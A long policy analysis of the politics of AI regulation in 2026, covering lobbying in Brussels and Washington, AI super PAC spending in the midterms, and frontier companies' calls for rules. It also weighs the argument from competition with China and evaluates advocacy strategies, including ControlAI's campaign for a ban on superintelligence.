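The digital industry spends about €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, over 50 percent more than four years earlier, according to research by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reported in Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025). LobbyControl's newer analysis, *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), gives €73 million for the sector's 23 biggest spenders, each of which declares at least €1 million. Companies declare these budgets themselves, and the totals cover all their lobbying, not just lobbying on AI. But the two groups said AI was the most lobbied subject in the first half of 2025, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025).

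While drafting the Digital Omnibus, the package that included the changes to the AI Act, the Commission held five workshops to hear how existing rules worked in practice. LobbyControl counted 114 companies and nine civil society organisations among the 138 attendees.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's text with industry papers. DigitalEurope, a trade association, had asked the Commission to clarify that coded data is not personal data if the recipient can't reasonably work out whose it is. The Commission proposed almost exactly that, which is better evidence of influence than a count of meetings. But the Commission may have reached the same view without the lobbyists, because its adviser Mario Draghi had already singled out data protection and the AI Act for deregulation in 2024. The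 two campaign groups also think insurers had more influence than technology companies on another change, to the rules on automated decisions.

These examples all concern data protection. The omnibus did not change the duties on frontier AI or their enforcement date, despite record lobbying budgets. Developers may not have fought those duties very hard, since most of the leading ones had signed the code of practice. Companies did want relief from the high-risk rules, and they got a delay. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, a month after saying it was not considering a pause.

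Companies can also ask the US government to press their case abroad. Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta lobbyist, said in February 2025 that the company would seek Trump's help when it felt European rules discriminated against it. According to LobbyControl, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen postponed a €1 billion fine on Google under a competition law in March 2026, reportedly to avoid American retaliation. Lobbying budgets don't reflect this pressure, because a US tariff threat costs the company almost nothing.

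### Lobbying in Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The companies' own figures add up to $5.79 million, a gap that Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes to different accounting methods. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology firm, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Earlier in the year, 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations spent $20 million in three months, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

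These totals don't show whether the lobbyists supported or opposed regulation. Infobae reports that Anthropic lobbied on children's online safety, chip exports and who should pay for data centres' electricity. OpenAI discussed cybersecurity evaluations, safety oversight and antitrust protections for competitors that share information. POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also wants more, including compulsory incident reports, liability rules and a government power to halt dangerous models.

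Nvidia is the clearest case of successful lobbying. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, according to Lau and colleagues. That decision concerned exports rather than the safety of AI models. The best evidence on lobbying over frontier AI rules is still that compulsory audits became law only in Illinois, where leading developers accepted them.

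### What campaign money bought in 2026

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the midterms. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and is backed by Anthropic. According to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Anthropic gave millions of dollars to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

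The side that wanted stricter rules also had plenty of money. Public First says it spent more than $63 million, compared with at least $54 million by Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Stan gives a lower total of $79 million for all AI super PACs, but that covers only House and Senate seats. At least on campaign spending, these figures contradict the claim Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI made to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

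Leading the Future has the better record on paper. Forty-one of the 48 candidates it backed won seats in Congress, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported, while Public First won 10 of 17. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. The races in which the money might have mattered went less well for it, according to Stan, NDTV Profit and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*:

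| Race | Money from AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and allied groups: $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
| Colorado's 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, the Republican incumbent | Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, won |
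| North Carolina's 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the Republican primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stricter rules: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost the general election |
| Alabama's 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the Republican primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Florida, governor | Leading the Future: over $2 million for Byron Donalds, a Republican | Donalds won, but supports state AI rules that the group's funders oppose |

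The Democratic wave probably decided several of these contests. Trump won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*), but Republicans lost in many places they expected to hold. The New York primary is more informative because both candidates were Democrats. Bores co-wrote New York's frontier AI law, and his defeat could frighten other legislators who are considering similar laws. But Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, and the losing side spent nearly twice as much, so the result is poor evidence that voters rejected regulation or that money decided the race.

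The primary also hurt the winners. It mobilised supporters of AI safety, and Brockman backed out of a second planned gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, NDTV Profit reports. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. By late October, only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge.

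Campaign money may still help block laws. A bill has to get through both chambers and past the president, and its opponents need to stop it at only one of those stages. A member who owes Leading the Future a favour could privately ask for a weaker bill without voting against regulation in public. Not all of the group's beneficiaries will do this. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among those it supported most, wants "federal guardrails". Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members will fear voters more than the industry's spending. Votes on compulsory audits or shutdown powers would show whether he is right.

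### When companies ask for rules

In September 2026 the two best-known frontier companies publicly asked for restraint. On the 9th, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

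There are reasons to think the companies' support for regulation is sincere. A company that fears its own technology but would fall behind if it slowed down alone would ask for rules that bind its competitors too. Amodei said last year that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", the Associated Press reports, and he has given $1 million to Public First. OpenAI's interest in antitrust protections also makes sense if it wants to coordinate, because competitors that agree to slow down could otherwise be sued. Supporting compulsory audits in Illinois was stronger evidence of sincerity than any essay, because the state made them law.

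But the companies could also be seeking a mild law that protects them from stricter ones. OpenAI asked for national rules, and a national law could override those of California, New York and Illinois. Brockman's donations support a group that wants such an override. Although he gave his own money and OpenAI's staff objected, the donations make it reasonable to ask what kind of national law the company wants. Anthropic has a commercial interest too, because rules that require what it already does would cost its competitors more than they cost Anthropic. Both companies signed Trump's largely voluntary accord before the end of September. The Associated Press reports that it is still unclear how much oversight AI companies would accept.

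Both explanations may be partly right, since an executive can honestly fear a catastrophe and still prefer a law that is cheap to follow. Companies' positions on Lori Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would help to distinguish them. The bill would impose federal duties and let states go further, so a company that supported it would accept new obligations without escaping stricter state laws. If a company supported only a version that overrides state laws, suspicion about its motives would be harder to dismiss.

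### The argument from competition with China

Opponents of unilateral rules argue that they would forfeit America's lead in AI. The rules would slow down American developers while Chinese developers, whom they don't bind, caught up, and the country with the most capable AI gains an economic and military advantage. Opponents also argue that the rules wouldn't prevent a catastrophe, because a Chinese company could build the dangerous system instead. Trump emphasises the economic part of this case. According to the Associated Press, he sees the industry as critical for global competition and as an engine of the stock market.

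The argument is weak against rules that cause little delay, such as audits carried out during development. It also depends on how far ahead American companies are, since a short delay would not erase a large lead. Its last step assumes that the Chinese government would let a company build a system that neither of them could control, but Beijing has its own reasons to prevent that.

One reply to the competition argument is that a country can apply its rules to every company that sells there. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act both cover foreign developers, so a Chinese company gains no advantage over an American one in those markets. This addresses the worry about unfair competition at home, but not the worry about who builds the most capable system first. A Chinese laboratory could still train a model for the army or for domestic customers without following any American rule.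 The AI Kill Switch Act could also miss a powerful Chinese model that Americans download for free, because it covers only systems that earned their developer at least $500 million in a year.

Another reply is that the United States already accepts economic costs for the sake of security when it restricts chip exports. According to Lau and colleagues, the revised AI OVERWATCH Act, which some members of Congress want to attach to the annual defence bill, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. American chipmakers would lose customers in one of the world's largest markets. But chip controls hurt Nvidia and help American AI developers stay ahead, whereas safety rules would burden the developers themselves. Politicians who are willing to make a chipmaker lose sales for security may therefore not accept slower progress in AI.

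The Trump administration's record on chips weakens its argument about China. By 11 May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to the technology company Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. In November Trump and Vice President Vance also pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate the chief executive who had resigned over the suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Hundreds of thousands of advanced chips would probably help China catch up more than a rule making American companies report incidents would, though a defender could say that selling chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. Nvidia's commercial interests seem to have counted for more than fear of China, as the growth-first view would predict.

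On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November. The talks weaken the claim that Beijing would never cooperate, but they don't limit what either country builds. They could also give opponents of regulation a new reason to delay it, since American negotiators might want to offer domestic limits in exchange for Chinese ones. An incident channel would work better if American companies had to report incidents to their own government first.

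Some American politicians use the rivalry with China to argue for regulation. After Nvidia's chief executive testified in December, Senator Elizabeth Warren said his conduct showed that Congress could not trust him and had to legislate to protect the country, the Associated Press reports. The new House caucus on AI safety says it wants to curb the dangers without sacrificing American leadership. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would make the National Security Agency review models before release, so a Republican can support compulsory testing as a defence measure. This approach works best for rules against theft, smuggling and cyberattacks, and is less useful for rules on loss of control, because an American system that escapes its developers is dangerous whether or not China has one.

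## What each view implies for advocacy

What campaigners for and against AI risk regulation should ask for, and whom they should ask, depends on how much support politicians will give. If most politicians already want binding rules, campaigners can ask for strict ones. If few will accept political damage, campaigners need a less politically risky request or a way to make politicians lose votes for not acting. Campaigners rarely state these assumptions, so most of those in the table are inferred from what each strategy would need to work.

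| Strategy | What has to be true about support | View it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for disclosure and audits that both parties accept | Many politicians will vote for rules that cost them little | Weak commitment |
| Ask openly for a ban on superintelligence | Politicians hold back mainly because they don't know about the danger | Broad support |
| Pass state laws before a federal one | States are readier to act than Washington, and Congress will leave their laws alone | Growth first, in Washington |
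| Draft measures for the next incident | An incident will raise support sharply but briefly | Event-driven |
| Work through allied governments | Allies want rules more than Washington does and can influence American companies | Growth first, in Washington |
| For opponents, seek pre-emption or voluntary accords | Mild measures will satisfy politicians, or their interest will fade | Weak commitment or event-driven |

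### Asking for rules that both parties accept

Nat Purser, whose institute wants mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that she is more optimistic about federal rules than she was a year ago. Rob Wiblin would begin with measures that already have supporters in both parties.

Wiblin adds three ways to make progress despite a hostile president. Congress could put money for the federal AI testing centre into a bill that keeps the government running, which a president can't easily veto. Senators could reject nominees whose views on AI are far from the Senate's. Committees could make AI company staff testify under oath about which models their company is training and whether it has withheld embarrassing safety results. Democratic chairs can call such hearings from January without Republican support, and the testimony might help them argue for a stricter bill later.

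The strategy could fail in two ways. Politicians might refuse even mild rules, in which case campaigners would have asked for less and still got nothing. Or they might pass a mild law and treat the subject as settled. For people who want strict rules, the worst result would be a disclosure law that also permanently stops states from adding their own rules. Wiblin doesn't think the popular measures are enough. He wants the race between companies to slow down while models are around human level, but he sees no supermajority in Congress for that yet.

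### Passing state laws first

Wiblin wants California to take "big steps immediately" as a stopgap until Congress can act. This makes sense if the main obstacle is the White House, since Trump can't veto a state law.

Advocacy at the state level works less well if state politicians are also unwilling to impose costly duties. California's legislators dropped compulsory audits in 2025, and a new governor will decide what happens to the proposals Newsom published in November. Congress could also override state laws. Even then, state advocacy might still influence federal law, because federal drafts tend to resemble the state laws they would replace. The FRONTIER Act, for example, has the same computing threshold as California's law.

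### Preparing for the next incident

Wiblin thinks an incident could soon make politicians 10 or 100 times more willing to act than they are today. It could be another attack like the one on Hugging Face, but one that also interrupts services ordinary people use. It could also be much worse, such as a rogue AI that nobody can fully shut down or a pandemic caused by AI. He therefore wants people to draft good legislation now, while they have time to think.

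He expects the politics to change in three ways after a severe incident. Today's bills are designed to interfere with AI companies as little as possible, but an angry public may want interference. The typical legislator involved will know less about AI than the specialists who negotiate now. And politicians will have to explain their response to voters in one simple message, which he guesses will be "ban superintelligence". A bill written for today's negotiators could therefore seem too mild and too technical.

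If no such incident happens, the drafts will go unused. Wiblin thinks waiting would be risky because companies may be able to fully automate AI research as early as 2027, so he wants some people to keep working on current policy.

An incident may also lead politicians to pass a different measure from the one campaigners want. After the cyberattack on Britain's benefits department, Burnham promised to pass a cyber security bill that was already before Parliament. After the Medicare breach, Australia promised rapid incident reports, which OpenAI had failed to provide. Both governments chose measures that matched the harm they had just seen. It will be hard to win support for a bill on loss of control after an attack in which people used AI as a tool. Campaigners might therefore do better to prepare several bills for different kinds of incident than to rely on one.

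### Working through allied governments

In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, founder of the British campaign group ControlAI, proposes a coalition of countries that would ban superintelligence at home and make sure no one else builds it. According to Stan, the parliamentarians who asked Burnham to support a ban in September also wanted "a coalition of the willing".

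Miotti would verify such agreements through the West's control over advanced chips. The United States holds much of that control, so a coalition without Washington would lose its best means of enforcement. Its members could still set conditions for selling AI in their own markets, as the EU does.

The strategy also assumes that allied governments want binding rules. If they don't, international talks can become a reason to delay domestic laws. In December 2025, ControlAI's supporters urged Starmer to distance Britain from American opposition to strict federal rules, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. A year later, his successor was seeking a global compact but had not introduced a frontier AI bill. If every government waits for the others, campaigners will get more declarations but no binding rules. A country that legislates first avoids this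 problem, though it risks losing access to some models.

### What opponents can do

Opponents of regulation also have to guess how strong support is and how long it will last. A voluntary accord suits them if politicians mainly want to be seen to act, or if the public soon stops paying attention. It could backfire if a signatory causes a serious incident. Andrew Charlton, the Australian assistant minister, argued that safety duties should be compulsory partly because voluntary codes are weak under competitive pressure.

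Pre-emption also depends on timing. In July Lori Trahan was willing to limit what states could require, but she was much less willing after Democrats won the House. Opponents of regulation who wanted one national standard might have got better terms in the summer. But if support for regulation falls before the next presidential election, those who refused a deal will have avoided duties they think would hurt the economy.

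### How ControlAI asks for support

ControlAI's campaign in Britain is the best-documented test of what happens when campaigners tell politicians about extinction risk and ask them to act. In *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI describes its method as designing policies against superintelligence, then informing everyone relevant in the democratic process and asking them to take a position.

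ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started. Its staff wrote to politicians to arrange meetings. Usually two of them attended each meeting, where they explained the danger and asked the politician to sign a public statement. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* warns of extinction, calls for the promised regulation, and says that specialised AI boosts growth and public services but that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. After politicians sign, the group encourages them to speak publicly and then to act in Parliament.

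The public stance is central to the method. An MP who is privately worried may stay silent for fear of looking foolish, but will find it easier to speak after dozens of colleagues have signed. García Martínez, who leads the British work, calls this building "common knowledge". She also learned to suggest practical next steps early in conversations, after a parliamentarian told her it was possible to "go home very aware and still not know what to do".

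According to lgonza, ControlAI's campaign had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings with politicians, and about 48.5 percent of those who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting.

If all 160 meetings had been with uncommitted politicians, that rate would have produced about 78 signatures. So roughly 47 people probably signed, for example by email, without first being persuaded in a meeting. This is consistent with García Martínez's claim that support began to spread between colleagues.

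The evaluators, who belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, declare a conflict of interest. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and was able to comment on the draft. Readers can check the signatories, because ControlAI publishes their names, but they can't check the meetings in the same way.

### Who accepts a meeting

The 48.5 percent rate applies only to people who agreed to meet ControlAI, and they are unlikely to be typical. García Martínez noticed that meetings went differently with politicians who had studied computer science, worked on environmental problems or had a child in the technology industry. These politicians may also be more likely to agree to meet.

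ControlAI's briefings have shifted towards MPs, who, unlike devolved politicians, can vote on a British AI law. In García Martínez, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, which covers the period up to May 2025, just over a third of the politicians were MPs and just under a third came from the devolved legislatures. By February 2026, MPs accounted for 42 percent of her 140 introductory briefings and devolved politicians for 22 percent.

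The success rate also rose. ControlAI reported in its plan, written after an early trial of less than three months, that more than one in three of the lawmakers it briefed had signed. The rate later reached almost one in two, perhaps because the briefings improved, earlier signatures reassured people or AI became more prominent in the news. García Martínez thinks sexual deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development helped.

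The essay also puts the signatories at 8.9 percent of all parliamentarians, but this figure seems to count devolved politicians among the signatories while leaving the other members of their legislatures out of the total. Westminster has roughly 1,450 MPs and peers, so the 93 who signed there were closer to 6 percent.

### Comparison with other British campaigns

Lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other campaigns. Three of them sought support in Parliament for a specific change, so they are the most useful comparisons.

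| Campaign | What it asked for | Supporters | Time | Supporters per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, from 2024 | Binding rules on the most powerful AI | 125, including 93 at Westminster | 16 months | 94 | No law |
| Zero Hour, from 2020 | Climate and Nature Bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5.5 years | 45 | Still campaigning |
| People's Pledge, from 2011 | Referendum on leaving the EU | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 87 | Referendum in 2016 |
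| The Big Ask, from 2005 | Binding climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | Climate Change Act 2008 |

ControlAI recruited 94 supporters a year, about twice Zero Hour's rate, but this comparison overstates its lead. All of Zero Hour's supporters sat at Westminster, while some of ControlAI's did not. At Westminster alone, ControlAI recruited about 70 a year. Among MPs, who matter most for passing a law, both campaigns recruited about 35 a year. The essay also counts from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September, which would lower ControlAI's overall rate to 75 a year.

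ControlAI started from a weaker position. When Zero Hour began, Parliament had already passed a climate law and adopted a net zero target, whereas few British politicians had heard of superintelligence in 2024. A campaign may also recruit quickly at first because it reaches the most sympathetic politicians early, and Zero Hour's average covers several more years.

The claim that ControlAI is unusually efficient is weaker. According to the essay, ControlAI gains about 31 signatories a year for each of its three staff who work on Parliament, which is more than Zero Hour gains. But by the essay's own count, Zero Hour has only one or two such staff, or 22 to 45 supporters each, so the two campaigns could be equally efficient.

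The Big Ask, a campaign by the environmental group Friends of the Earth, is the most important comparison because it ended in a law. MPs supported it by signing an early day motion, which they can do easily, so its 412 signatures don't necessarily show more commitment than ControlAI's. But the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began. ControlAI's campaign had been running for almost as long by the King's Speech of May 2026, which contained no AI bill.

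Pressure from voters may explain much of the difference. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask, roughly 300 per constituency, and more than 100 organisations joined the coalition. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent just over 10,000 emails, about 15 per constituency, and the essay attributes only five to ten signatures to those emails. A briefing can persuade an MP that AI is dangerous, but an MP who receives 300 letters may also conclude that ignoring the danger could lose votes, so letters matter more if commitment is weak.

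The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, similarly argues that public support often comes years before political action, and that advocates have to turn opinions into demands politicians can't resist. Its examples are marijuana legalisation, term limits and universal health insurance. Congress has not enacted term limits for its own members or universal health insurance, so popular support can last for decades without producing a federal law. The marijuana example is more encouraging for campaigners who start with the states, since many states legalised the drug while it remained illegal under federal law.

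### From a signature to a vote

Signing ControlAI's statement does not commit an MP to vote for any particular bill. The number of supporters falls as the action becomes more specific. By spring 2026, the campaign's briefings had led to about 20 public statements on extinction risk, according to lgonza, and 11 MPs had co-sponsored the amendment on emergency shutdown powers. Even if all 11 had signed the statement, they would make up only about a quarter of the MPs who signed it. But an amendment doesn't need many names, so the organisers may not have asked everyone.

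The People's Pledge, a campaign for an EU referendum, is a better example of commitment. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party's instructions and voted for a referendum. They lost the vote, but their leaders saw how many MPs were willing to rebel over the issue. Labour MPs have not yet voted against the government in comparable numbers to get an AI law.

Most of ControlAI's supporters do not decide which bills the government introduces. The group has presented a draft bill to the prime minister's office and briefed officials there, but much of its work has been with backbench MPs and peers. If ministers are only weakly committed to regulation, more backbench signatures could still persuade them that delay is becoming awkward. If they have decided to put growth first, the campaign would need enough Labour MPs willing to rebel.

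A campaign can also lose supporters at an election. The Conservative Environment Network, another campaign in the comparison, fell from more than 130 MPs before the 2024 election to 49 after it because it recruited from one party. ControlAI's supporters come from all the main parties, which should make it less vulnerable to such losses.

### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI has used the same method abroad with fewer staff. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and lgonza says this led to several hearings on superintelligence. The group has also briefed politicians in Germany. This shows that politicians in other countries will accept meetings, but not how many changed their minds.

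In the United States, ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices by spring 2026. It now reports over 100 briefings for members and staff, and says citizens have used its tools to send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. The number of messages is far higher than the number of emails in the campaign's British effort, though the United States has about five times as many people.

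ControlAI's American campaign asks for a global ban. It doesn't support moratoriums on data centres, because they would not stop someone from building superintelligence elsewhere. The group therefore gives up a popular cause that might bring in new supporters. If the group is right about the danger, this position keeps politicians from mistaking a local building ban for a solution. But it leaves the group without an easy way to use the anger voters showed in November.

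### Whether asking for a ban helps milder bills

Campaigners who want strict rules disagree about whether asking for milder ones is useful or a distraction. Miotti argues that "pacing" AI development would do nothing to reduce the threat, because companies would still reach superintelligence, only later. Wiblin thinks the extra time could prevent a disaster by letting companies test their models and get better at controlling them. They disagree about whether researchers can learn to control superintelligence. A delay might be enough if researchers can, but would otherwise only postpone the danger.

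Purser's proposal for audits doesn't require politicians to decide whether the danger is manageable or calls for a ban, since an audit could be useful either way. But Phil Aroneanu wants to halt frontier development first, so that Congress has time to write a good law. After the midterms, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, also said that a pause, regulation and a superintelligence ban should be at the top of her party's agenda "on day 1", according to The Standard.

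Research on social movements offers some evidence about whether a radical request helps a moderate one. In theory, a radical group can help a moderate one by making it look more reasonable, which researchers call a positive radical flank effect. The radical group could also hurt the moderate one by damaging the whole movement's reputation.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants first read about an activist group with either moderate or radical aims and either moderate or radical tactics. They then read about a second, moderate group, described the same way to everyone. In the first experiment, on animal rights, the radical aim was to end all human consumption of animals, and the radical tactics included blocking traffic and throwing animal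 blood on meat delivery trucks.

Radical tactics by the first group slightly raised average support for the moderate one, from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69 to 73 in a second experiment on climate change, which used a different scale. In the animal rights experiment, radical aims made no detectable difference to support for the moderate group, although participants identified with it slightly more. Radical aims lowered average support for the group that held them from 4.46 to 2.53.

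*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, however, found no sign that extreme protests helped a more moderate group, and found that they reduced support for climate policies such as a carbon tax. In *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, moderate climate activists gained support by actively distancing themselves from radicals.

### What this means for the Sanders and Casar bill

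The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has a radical aim, but Sanders and Casar are pursuing it by the ordinary means of trying to pass a law, so the findings on blockades and vandalism don't apply. The closest result is that radical aims neither helped nor harmed the moderate group, which suggests that the bill has little direct effect on public support for the FRONTIER Act. But these experiments measured ordinary people's reactions to activists, so they provide little evidence about legislators bargaining over a bill.

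A strict bill could help in that bargaining if it had some chance of passing and companies feared it enough to accept a milder one. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish article from September, judged that neither the American nor the British ban was likely to become law. Democrats have since won Congress, but Trump could still veto the American ban. For now it is a weak threat, although another serious incident could make it more credible.

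The bill is also easy for opponents to attack. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) criticized it before Sanders had introduced it, calling its supporters "doomers" who want the government to control AI. The conservative site objected to the aim of a worldwide ban, which it said the Senate had no authority to enforce. It also repeated a claim that ControlAI had written the bill in London with money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. But the evidence RedState quotes is only that ControlAI "consulted on" the American bill. Even that role lets opponents present the bill as a foreign campaign, which is awkward for a Republican who wants to support milder rules.

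Simpson and colleagues warn that opponents can deliberately link moderates to radicals, which could cancel or even reverse any benefit. There is little sign of this so far. After Sanders introduced his bill for a ban, Republican Mike Lawler sponsored a bill on compulsory reviews, and eight Republicans joined the new House caucus on AI safety, though the proposed ban may have deterred others.

Moderates can also distance themselves from the ban, as George Whitesides did when he rejected a choice between doing nothing and banning AI. That would be sensible if the Austrian result held for legislators. But Casar belongs to the same caucus, and an open quarrel with him might lose votes from Democrats who support the ban. A moderate could avoid attacking Casar's bill and instead explain that the FRONTIER Act lets companies keep developing AI.

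The pause in the Sanders bill may be more controversial than its ban. Miotti says ControlAI has shared a different draft with congressional offices in both parties, one that would prohibit superintelligence but let other AI development continue. He points out that Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, both signed an October 2025 letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. A bill without the general pause might have a better chance of attracting a Republican sponsor, but it would still need to define superintelligence narrowly enough to avoid banning ordinary AI research.

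### Campaigners and politicians who changed their approach

ControlAI now asks for more than it did in 2025. In its original British statement, it asked only for binding regulation, but by August 2026 the front page of its *Superintelligent AI* called for a prohibition. García Martínez says that once parliamentarians understood the problem, the group could talk to them more directly about a ban. The group's early plan had already included a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, along with a licensing system for advanced AI.

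This gradual approach has had some success. By September more than 70 MPs and peers had asked for a ban, compared with 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May. The two groups may include different people, and the summer's incidents and Jacob Coxon's resignation probably helped. But most of the support seems to have lasted when the request became much stricter, which is evidence against the warning that asking for too much drives politicians away. It is weaker evidence about ministers, who refused the ban and have not introduced the milder law either.

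In September 2026, Scott Wiener and other sponsors of state frontier AI laws also asked for more, calling for an agreement on the pace of development. Unlike ControlAI, they had already turned their first request into law.

*In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reported Ted Lieu's doubts about what harm a law would prevent. His later kill switch bill lists several such harms. A campaigner who meets a legislator with the same doubts could begin with a specific harm and the duty that would reduce it.
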